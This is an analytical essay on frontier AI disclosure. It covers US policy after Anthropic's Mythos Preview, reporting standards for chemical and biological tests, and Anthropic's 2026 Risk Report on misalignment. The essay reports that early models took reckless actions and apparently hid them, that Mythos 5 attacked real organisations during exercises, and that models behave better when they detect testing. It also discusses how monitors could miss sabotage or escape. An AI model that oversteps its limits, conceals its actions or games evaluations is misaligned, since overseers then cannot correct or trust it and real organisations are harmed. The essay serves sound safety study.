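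The order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is milder. Developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The order rules out mandatory licences. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which addresses the bottleneck Anthropic's partners had run into.

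Federal testing had started long before Mythos Preview. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made new agreements in early May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These extended older partnerships, which NIST had renegotiated, and CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Mythos Preview may have sped up the new agreements.

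The strongest government action was the one least connected to the April card. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying, while Mythos Preview stayed available. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern, but the company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. If so, a private report about Fable 5, rather than Mythos Preview, led to the order. The government later lifted the controls on Mythos 5, according to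 a notice on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

So the model and the private briefings probably explain most of what the government did, but publication made it harder for the government to do nothing. Officials who are told of a danger in private can ignore it without the public knowing. After 7 April, journalists and members of Congress knew enough to ask officials what they were doing about it.

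### "Proven safe"

On 6 May Hassett told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order under which developers would release risky future models "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, quotes the remark in full. Tests cannot prove a model safe, because failing a task in testing does not prove that the model is unable to do it.

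The comparison with medicines makes the standard sound more ordinary than it is. The Ada Lovelace Institute had noted that regulators know roughly how people will use a drug, but not how people will use a language model. Even with that knowledge, the US drug regulator approves a drug only for a stated use and dose, and it accepts known side effects if the benefits are large enough. Goldman also quotes Rob van der Veer, a software security specialist, who supports testing models but wants people to "design the system as if the model can still fail".

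The June order dropped this standard. Its tests are meant to determine whether a model's hacking ability exceeds a threshold, which testing can help to establish. The order does not define what would make a model safe. People may still mistake the tests for a safety review, and Tech Policy Press argues that a secret evaluation by the National Security Agency does not amount to one. Classified results also give the public no early warning. The small hospital's IT manager would learn nothing from them unless an official chose to share something.

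### Disclosure before a release can still be late

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, six weeks before the card appeared. The company was worried that the model might damage internal systems, so it first held a 24-hour review, which it had never done before. The model passed, but in later use early versions on rare occasions took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in a few cases seemed to hide what they had done.

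METR had warned of this kind of problem in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that before a model is released, thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and it can pursue goals nobody intended. Testing just before release is too late for all of these. METR wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to disclose how they will handle the risks of models they have not released. It does not ask them to announce every ability immediately; security researchers also wait before they publish a flaw.

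Rules tied to a release also have practical drawbacks. Companies are in a hurry to launch, so staff will rush any document that could delay it. A company could also avoid the duty by using its best model only internally. Moving the deadline to the start of internal use would create the same rush earlier and force companies to reveal unannounced products.

Regular reports, say every three months, would avoid most of this, but some would come out after a risky model was already in use. That is acceptable if models improve slowly enough for the last report to remain a good guide to the next model. That is harder to assume after Mythos Preview, because Anthropic found that its gains were above the previous trend. At the rate the UK institute estimated in February, the length of hacking task that leading models can handle grows by more than half in three months.

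Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose what such reports could contain. They are concerned with models that do sensitive work inside a developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining important systems, even if the public can use the same models. Their list has four parts:

- Capabilities: how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and how much computing power they use.
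- Use: which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safeguards: how the developer monitors the models, and whether anyone has tried to fool the monitoring.
- Governance: who has access, which uses the developer forbids, and what it will do if a model behaves badly.

If a company will not disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the capability gap between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, the share of training changes that experts review, and the behaviours the company watches for along with its planned responses. The capability gap is the most useful early indicator because outsiders could see how far ahead the unreleased models are. The other items mostly help people judge how careful the company is.

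Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly, with a summary for the public and the details for regulators or trusted evaluators. California already requires confidential summaries of the risks of internal use, so some developers could build on those. The researchers admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports. Giving evaluators access would help. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. A METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

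### The costs of publishing early

Early disclosure can reveal trade secrets. Competitors could learn about a new training run months before the product appears if a company reported how it divides its computing power. If the report showed a large shift towards automated research, rivals might speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues think that rounded figures, short delays and confidential reports would deal with most of this. They are less sure about embarrassment, which may lead a company that must publish its findings not to look very hard for problems.

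Attackers can read the reports too. A detailed account of a monitoring system shows them what it misses, and a description of an unfixed flaw comes close to telling them how to exploit it. Anthropic's hashes did a good job of hiding the details of unfixed flaws, but they could not hide the news that a model with little human help can find serious flaws in software that experts had checked for decades. A hostile government might have found that news alone useful. Without publication, such a government would probably still have learned it soon, but many defenders would not have.

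A company that warns people about its model's power is also advertising the model. Anthropic planned to charge its partners for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out, and the warning also reached many other potential customers. In *Mythos or mirage*, published by the security firm Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) urged readers to "look past the marketing" to the difficulties of running such a system. The UK results are the best evidence against the suspicion that the danger was mostly publicity, because a government institute with nothing to sell watched the model take over a simulated network that no earlier model had been able to take over.

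The claim of thousands of flaws is harder to check, because Anthropic and its partners did the counting. The hashes help a little, because once a maintainer has fixed a flaw and Anthropic has published its description, anyone can confirm that the company had written it by 7 April. They would still have to judge for themselves how serious the flaw was.

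## Reports on biological and chemical risk tests and the details they leave out

Developers who test a model for knowledge of how to make biological or chemical weapons may never be able to publish the whole test. Anthropic can describe a software flaw in full once somebody has fixed it, but no similar fix makes weapons knowledge safe to publish. Developers often publish a score with little context, which readers can easily misjudge.

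A report might state that a model got 60 of 100 virology questions right. That score is worrying if trained virologists average 40, but fairly reassuring if students average 70 because the questions are multiple choice and easy to guess. If the model refused 30 of the questions, the score probably understates its capability, because it got 60 of the 70 it attempted right, or about 86%.

### The STREAM standard

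In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for what these reports should contain, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, but doesn't fully cover human uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it.

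| Category | Criteria | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would show the model has or lacks the ability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who wrote and checked the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how often graders agreed |
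| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the methods testers used to draw out its full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How qualified people did on the same test, with what time and tools, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
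| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results before release, and any disagreements |

On each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum requirement, a full point for also meeting a further one, and nothing otherwise. For example, a report would earn the full point for specifying that staff had "two weeks" to consider the results, while a vaguer statement might earn half. Graders score each benchmark separately, but they can apply the interpretation criteria once to the whole report.

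A developer gets no credit for information that appears only in another document. Even if the scientists who designed a benchmark published human scores for it, the developer has to repeat them in its own report. Few readers will look up a separate paper for every test in a system card, so the rule is reasonable, even if it seems fussy.

Some of the most useful criteria concern what the developer expected before testing. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a developer who tells an outside body in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science students, would rule out expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score would call for more testing. Without such a commitment, a developer could see a score of 63% and then decide that the danger starts at 65%.

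The standard also requires a forecast of how much the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. For a model whose weights will be public, the forecast must also cover the next 12 to 24 months. Full credit requires a tentative estimate of when a model in the same family might reach an important danger threshold. This may be the most valuable item on the list for anyone who wants early warning.

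STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a report could earn full marks while describing a badly designed test or a dangerous model. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

### Scores for three reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. Some other developers reported little. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a table showing that it had found no biological or chemical test results for the main models of DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI. Meta had reported doing such tests but gave no numbers.

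Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23. Eight of these were fully met by at least one of the three reports for at least one test, another eight were partly met at best, and the other seven were not met by any report.

The reporting on individual tests was less complete than this combined record. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Developers could therefore improve their reports a lot just by copying one another's practices. For example, all three reports included a version of the same virology test, but only the Gemini report gave confidence intervals and only the other two gave human scores.

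Most notably, all three reports left out sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a clear statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests but had not explained how combined results would raise or lower the risk rating.

Reed and colleagues show how some omissions can mislead. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

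OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one answer. On a harder version, where the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The format of a test can therefore matter a lot to people looking for early indicators, since a reader who saw only the first pair of scores could have concluded that progress had stalled. The test's makers recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report was published, so OpenAI could hardly have followed their advice.

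Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but didn't show any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult process. Publishing a single question with the dangerous parts blacked out would have helped.

All three graders had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score some items differently. Two of them scored most tests independently before the group settled disagreements, and the companies could comment on the results. The larger limitation is that all three reports came out before STREAM existed.

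Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for the system cards of 2026. The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+, xAI a D−, and the other four an F. The reviewers found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models they examined, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. These grades mainly concern the testing, so they don't show whether reporting has improved. There are signs that it has in places. For example, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives the score above which the company considers a result notable, which is part of what STREAM requires.

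### Results with and without safeguards

STREAM requires a report to state which safeguards were on during a test. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should go further and publish results both with and without safeguards.

Suppose testers put 100 hazardous questions to three imaginary models and count the useful answers.

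| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 80 | 78 |

If developers published only the results with safeguards, A and B would look equally harmless, even though A's safeguards block most of the answers it could give. Someone who completely bypassed the safeguards could get up to 75 more answers from A, but only one more from B. Thieves who stole A's weights and removed its safeguards could also get up to 75 more answers from it.

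If developers published only the results without safeguards, A and C would look equally dangerous. But A's safeguards worked and C's barely did, so an ordinary user who asked these questions would get five useful answers from A and 78 from C.

Real models have shown the same pattern. Bowen and colleagues gave four models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70% to 75% right. The researchers then asked 39 more dangerous questions that required written answers. GPT-4o complied with about half, and o1 with only 10% to 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but got only 45% of the chemistry questions right. Judged by the dangerous questions alone, o1 would look similar to Gemini, even though it did about as well as GPT-4o on the chemistry questions. The mild questions were only a stand-in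 for testing versions without safeguards, which the researchers could not access.

The two results also lead to different decisions. A developer with a model like A might offer it through its own servers, but should guard the weights closely and not publish them. Model B might be safe to release even if it complied with every dangerous request, because it could give few useful answers. If its refusals were weak, the developer should still fix the safeguards before building a more capable model.

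One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, because refusals don't matter yet if a model lacks the dangerous knowledge, and that knowledge matters less if the safeguards are reliable. Bowen and colleagues reply that the results should also help people plan for better models and for safeguards that fail. Their reply is strongest for models like A, whose developer asks the public to rely on safeguards that attackers will keep trying to break.

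Reporting both numbers is still not quite enough. Model A's five answers came from plain requests, and a simple attack template can raise that number sharply, as happened in the 2024 UK test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bowen and colleagues therefore also want developers to report how well safeguards withstand deliberate attacks. The difference between the two numbers also doesn't always measure the safeguards alone. In two tests in OpenAI's o1 system card, the version with safeguards scored higher. McCaslin and colleagues suggest this may be because training a model not to refuse can make it less capable.

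When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, OpenAI's system card for o1 was the best example of publishing results both with and without safeguards. Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but had not defined the term or published the corresponding results with safeguards.

### Reasons to leave details out

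Some details could help people misuse a model. A test question may itself contain dangerous information, and a description of how testers got past the safeguards is a set of instructions for doing so. Biosecurity specialists also worry that a report could give a malicious person a new idea, even if it doesn't explain how to carry it out.

Publishing a test can spoil it too. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so a later model may do well on the test because it saw the answers in training. A company might also withhold its elicitation methods or training data because competitors could copy them.

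These are good reasons for withholding some things, but they don't explain many of the omissions in the 2025 reports. Knowing the number of questions in a test or the average score of human experts doesn't help an attacker, and developers could sometimes have copied the expert score from the paper that introduced the benchmark. Publishing one redacted question reveals little and leaves the rest of the test usable. Publishing the statistical uncertainty is also harmless, and leaving it out can mislead readers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better.

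Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities, is much harder to report safely. Readers need to know how hard the testers tried, since a low score may reflect a lack of effort. But a criminal could use the same prompts and extra training to bring out a dangerous ability. A developer can still publish the hours spent and the general kinds of tools used while keeping the exact prompts private.

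### Different versions for different readers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes sorting information into three tiers by how widely it can safely circulate. It reflects discussions among the industry group's member companies, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Readers | Main contents |
|---|---|
| The public | The question under study, general methods, models tested, a redacted sample question, main findings and limitations |
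| Trusted networks, such as government agencies and selected researchers | Detailed threat scenarios, methods and analysis, and techniques for improving the model's performance |
| The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses, training data and private test sets |

The tiers can change with the results. The Forum notes that some experts want more openness when a company argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there should be less to hide. When a model crosses a danger threshold, developers may publish little beyond the overall risk level. This is sensible for security, but the public may then get the least detail about the most dangerous models. The risk level can still serve as a warning, though outsiders will have trouble checking whether it is accurate.

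ISED, the Canadian department that houses the country's AI safety institute, recommends openness by default and deliberate decisions about exceptions. It also distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies and the developer. An evaluator who can't publish a set of questions should explain how experts made and checked it, and could add invented examples. ISED also recommends keeping a large part of many test sets private to prevent contamination, and disclosing evaluators' conflicts of interest.

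Under STREAM, a developer that withholds a sensitive detail from its public report can still get credit by giving the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the report. Bowen and colleagues similarly suggest that government institutes receive the full results and write public summaries. California's SB 53 sets its own rules for what developers may redact.

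Giving a private report to vetted readers works only if they are competent and free to report bad news. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks developers for versions with and without safeguards and discloses which ones it received. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not to remove a finding because it makes their model look bad. SecureBio also states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions, and publishes its own reports where it can. But the Future of Life Institute found that payments from developers and unclear rights to publish limited the independence of some testers. A private report also doesn't warn the public if its readers keep the findings to themselves, as the UK institute did with its biology results in 2024.

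### Whether more detail helps ordinary readers

Most of the details in STREAM are useful mainly to experts. Few members of the public can judge whether an automated grader agreed with human graders often enough. The public may benefit indirectly if an expert finds a serious fault and a journalist reports it, but the first headlines will already have appeared by then.

A few details would help almost any reader. Someone with no training in biology can understand that a model did better than most experts, or that it gave 80 dangerous answers without safeguards and five with them. They can also understand that the risk rating would have been higher if the model had passed one more test, which shows how close the decision was.

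More detail could also cause misreading, because people may treat careful reporting as evidence of safety. If companies start to advertise their STREAM scores, readers could easily mistake full marks for reporting for full marks for safety. McCaslin and colleagues checked whether graders using a draft of the standard reached similar scores, but not whether the public draws better conclusions from a fuller report. Until someone tests that on ordinary readers, the claim that more detail prevents misreading rests mostly on common sense.

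Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, try to help by adding a layer of interpretation to published results. Their online tool collects about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checks four things:

- whether the report gives the settings someone would need to repeat the test
- how complete the documentation is
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the score
- whether scores from different sources are comparable.

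Researchers can see the missing settings in detail, while other readers get a plain summary of what the test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. If a report leaves out the prompt, for example, they see "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

The tool has already shown large gaps in public reporting. About 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time. These figures cover AI tests in general, so they don't show how well companies report biological and chemical tests.

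The plain summaries address a real need, since the policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said officials have little time to piece together technical results. They mostly liked the tool, but there were only 12 of them, and there has not yet been a systematic study of how people use it. The tool also depends on what others publish, so it can show that a report leaves out the human comparison, but it can't supply the score of a private weapons test. Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades or pass marks, so a card for model A could explain the figures of 80 and 5 clearly and still leave readers to decide whether five dangerous answers are too many.

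## Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and what it means by low risk

Anthropic publishes its argument from test scores to a judgement of risk separately from its system cards, in a risk report that comes out every three to six months and covers several models at once. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and considers three dangers: misaligned models, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned when it acts in ways that its developers did not intend and that a reasonable person would object to. The part on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, gives evidence for each, and concludes that the risk is "low", whereas Anthropic had called it "very low" in February.

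### The danger the report considers

Anthropic is concerned with a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it, without anyone telling it to, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. For example, a model that helps with safety research might alter the results so that its successors look safer than they are. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model could hold back effort on safety research or undermine it directly, plant something in code or training data to help future models, escape the company's control, or keep running unnoticed inside it. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

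In this part of the report, "low risk" is a much narrower claim than it seems. It does not cover harm from a model's mistakes, such as accidentally wiping a hospital's records, or from misuse, such as a criminal using the model to break into a bank. It also leaves out false information and job losses.

At least one news report understated the danger. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) called tampering of this kind "smaller hazards" and contrasted it with catastrophic harms such as biological weapons, but Anthropic classes both as catastrophic. The mistake is understandable because a falsified experiment hurts nobody right away.

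The argument mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2, as they stood on 15 July 2026. The report disclosed Model 2's existence, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that the company did not plan to release it. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, which gives the public an early indicator of the unreleased model's capability.

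### Eight claims and one conclusion

The table quotes Anthropic on how likely or serious each item is. The last column sorts the claims only roughly, because most of them mix measurement with judgement.

| | Subject of the claim | Anthropic's wording | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities, meaning they can undermine oversight on purpose without detection | "unlikely" | Mostly measurement |
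| 2 | Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about | "low" | Observed behaviour, and judgement about what caused it |
| 3 | Severe misalignment exists across many situations and nobody has noticed | "very unlikely" | Tests and experiments, and judgement about how far they apply |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations | "low" | Mostly judgement |
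| 5 | Anthropic would prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment in rows 2 and 4 | "likely" | Tests of monitoring, and judgement about how a model would behave |
| 6 | Anthropic would prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment in row 3 | "somewhat likely" | Judgement |
| 7 | The list of pathways covers the dangers that matter | "sufficient" | Judgement |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone put there deliberately | "low" | Judgement about difficulty and motive |

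The claim about covert capabilities matters most. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at misbehaving only at chosen moments. Looking for misbehaviour and finding little is good evidence that there is little, but the evidence is much weaker if models can hide it.

Anthropic has four reasons for thinking its models are not severely misaligned across many situations. Earlier models with similar training did not seem to be. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see. The new models' own training probably did not cause such misalignment, and alignment tests did not reveal it. Anthropic considers it "unlikely" based on the earlier models alone or the tests alone, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on the experiments alone or the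 training alone. Based on all four reasons, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely".

Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such misalignment starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each of the four reasons halves the odds. The odds are then 1 to 64, a chance of about 1.5%. But most of these reasons hold only if someone would have seen the bad behaviour. If there is a 10% chance that the models have the covert capabilities to hide it, and the reasons are worthless in that case, the overall chance is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1.5%, or about 3.4%, which is more than double the earlier figure.

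To combine the claims, Anthropic breaks the expected harm from each kind of misalignment into three factors:

chance that it exists × harm it would do × share of that harm that nobody prevents

It then adds up the results for known misalignment, unnoticed misalignment across many situations, and unnoticed misalignment in certain situations. It also adds dangers outside the eight pathways and deliberate sabotage by people to that total.

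Known misalignment certainly exists, so it adds little risk only if the harm is minor and oversight works. Anthropic does not deny that unnoticed misalignment across many situations could do great damage, but it considers the risk small mainly because it thinks such misalignment is very unlikely. For misalignment that appears only in certain situations, Anthropic relies partly on the models' limited abilities, because a model would have to get many steps right in a row to cause a catastrophe.

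By this reasoning the risk would be "very low", but Anthropic rated it "low" because several incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The final rating therefore came from a judgement about how far to trust the argument, not from the argument itself. Mowshowitz disputes several of the claims but agrees with this adjustment.

### Whether Anthropic would notice

In late July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked real organisations during exercises that should have been simulated. The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar problem on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual filters off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people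 and organisations. Anthropic had not reviewed those transcripts when it published the Risk Report ten days after the institute's disclosure. It published its own analysis on 23 October.

These incidents bear on the claim that Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe. The company argues that a model trying to cause harm would have to make many attempts, that many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors, and that it would notice at least one and respond. Suppose that Anthropic monitors half of all attempts and recognises one in five of those. It would catch a single attempt 10% of the time, but if the model tried 50 times, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. Even weak monitoring therefore works well against a persistent model, but it works badly if the model needs only one attempt or if all its attempts escape detection for the same reason.

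Anthropic's monitoring did have a gap. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar objected that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office found no sign that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents.

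Anthropic replies that its models' actions were misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide the evidence. This supports the claim that known misalignment does limited harm, but not the claim that Anthropic would notice misalignment, because the company took three months to find behaviour that no model had tried to conceal. However, the incidents happened in tests, and Anthropic may monitor ordinary internal work more closely.

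Mowshowitz also objects to the list of pathways. Anthropic thought of eight dangers and explained why each was under control, but the list can't establish that there are no others, and the explanations are little evidence about any it missed. Mowshowitz agrees that the list is still useful, because outsiders can dispute a specific danger more easily than a general feeling that things are fine.

In another objection, Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would prevent harm from misalignment it had not noticed. But a company that limits what every model can access, and has people check important changes, will prevent some harm even from a model it wrongly trusts. "Somewhat likely" seems about as strong a claim as Anthropic could make here.

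Anthropic itself lists four limitations. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations might be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects. Finally, "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

### Good behaviour in front of the examiner

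Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, makes it hard to learn from alignment tests how the model behaves in use. Police would have the same difficulty if they measured speeds only from marked cars, because drivers slow down when they see one. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive people and recognise tests could seem harmless in testing and act differently in use.

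*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments in which harmful behaviour that models try to hide became more common when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested, and less common when they strengthened it. This awareness therefore seems to cause some of the models' good behaviour.

Models have also become better at recognising tests, but they mention it less often. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. In December 2026 the institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That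 figure isn't directly comparable with the 80%, because considering a possibility is easier than identifying a test correctly.

A rough calculation shows how much evidence testers could lose when a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent test scenarios. If it never suspected a test, testers could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in no more than about 0.3% of similar situations. Now suppose it suspected a test in 960 of the scenarios, and that it always behaves well when it suspects one. Only the other 40 scenarios are evidence of how it acts when it suspects nothing, and the limit rises to about 7%. A model that misbehaved 5% of the time when it didn't suspect a test would still have about a 13% chance of passing all 40.

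This is close to the worst case. A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. If it has the same suspicion in ordinary use, its behaviour in tests may even be a good guide to its behaviour there. Testers can also check whether the awareness affects behaviour by suppressing it inside the model, as they did with Mythos Preview. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have enough access to do this too.

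Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company found that the model was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic still rated the risk as low.

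A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also cause harm directly. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, so the mistaken belief explains only part of what went wrong.

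### From 186 pages to one sentence

On 22 September, less than six weeks after the Risk Report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The executive summary of the model's system card has one sentence on the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe. In it, Anthropic wrote that its view "remains" the one from the August report, that this risk is "low". The sentence is accurate and directs readers to the full argument. A ban on misleading statements, such as California's, would probably not apply to it.

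It still leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge it. The August argument was about Mythos 5 and Model 2, not Opus 5.5. It concerned models with powerful access inside organisations, above all Anthropic, where the company can monitor them. It assumed that the models could not easily hide misbehaviour and that oversight would catch persistent attempts. Its cut-off date was 15 July, before Anthropic began the review that uncovered its incidents.

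The Opus 5.5 summary also leaves out the change in the rating. On 24 July Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5 that relied on an earlier finding of "very low" alignment risk for Claude Fable 5. The August report raised the risk rating to "low". The Mythos 5.1 card, published on 1 September, described the risk as "low rather than very low", and Anthropic gave the incidents as the reason. Three weeks later, the Opus 5.5 summary said the risk "remains" low, so someone who started there would think the rating had not changed.

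It's reasonable for a company to reuse an argument instead of writing 186 new pages for every release, but this works best when the new model is clearly weaker than the ones the argument covers. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many tests, so readers need to know why the old argument still applies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports new alignment tests, including the best score of any model so far on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios. Evaluation awareness weakens this kind of evidence, and Anthropic said in the same announcement that its alignment testing "still has limits".

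The announcement could also mislead readers about what METR tested. METR (2026) spent ten business days testing how far the model might speed up AI research, and wrote that its summary did not try to assess whether the model had "particular alignment properties". But the announcement gives the model's alignment score right after mentioning that outside evaluators, including METR, tested the model before release, so a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that METR had checked its alignment.

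### What outsiders reviewed and what Anthropic removed

METR reviewed the Risk Report's section on misalignment, but with little access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review appeared on 20 October, four weeks after the Opus 5.5 card repeated the rating.

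The section on automated AI research got a much deeper review, for which Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress relative to the pace without AI's help. Anthropic had concluded that they had not, though with less confidence than before. METR's review of the February edition, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was harsher and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

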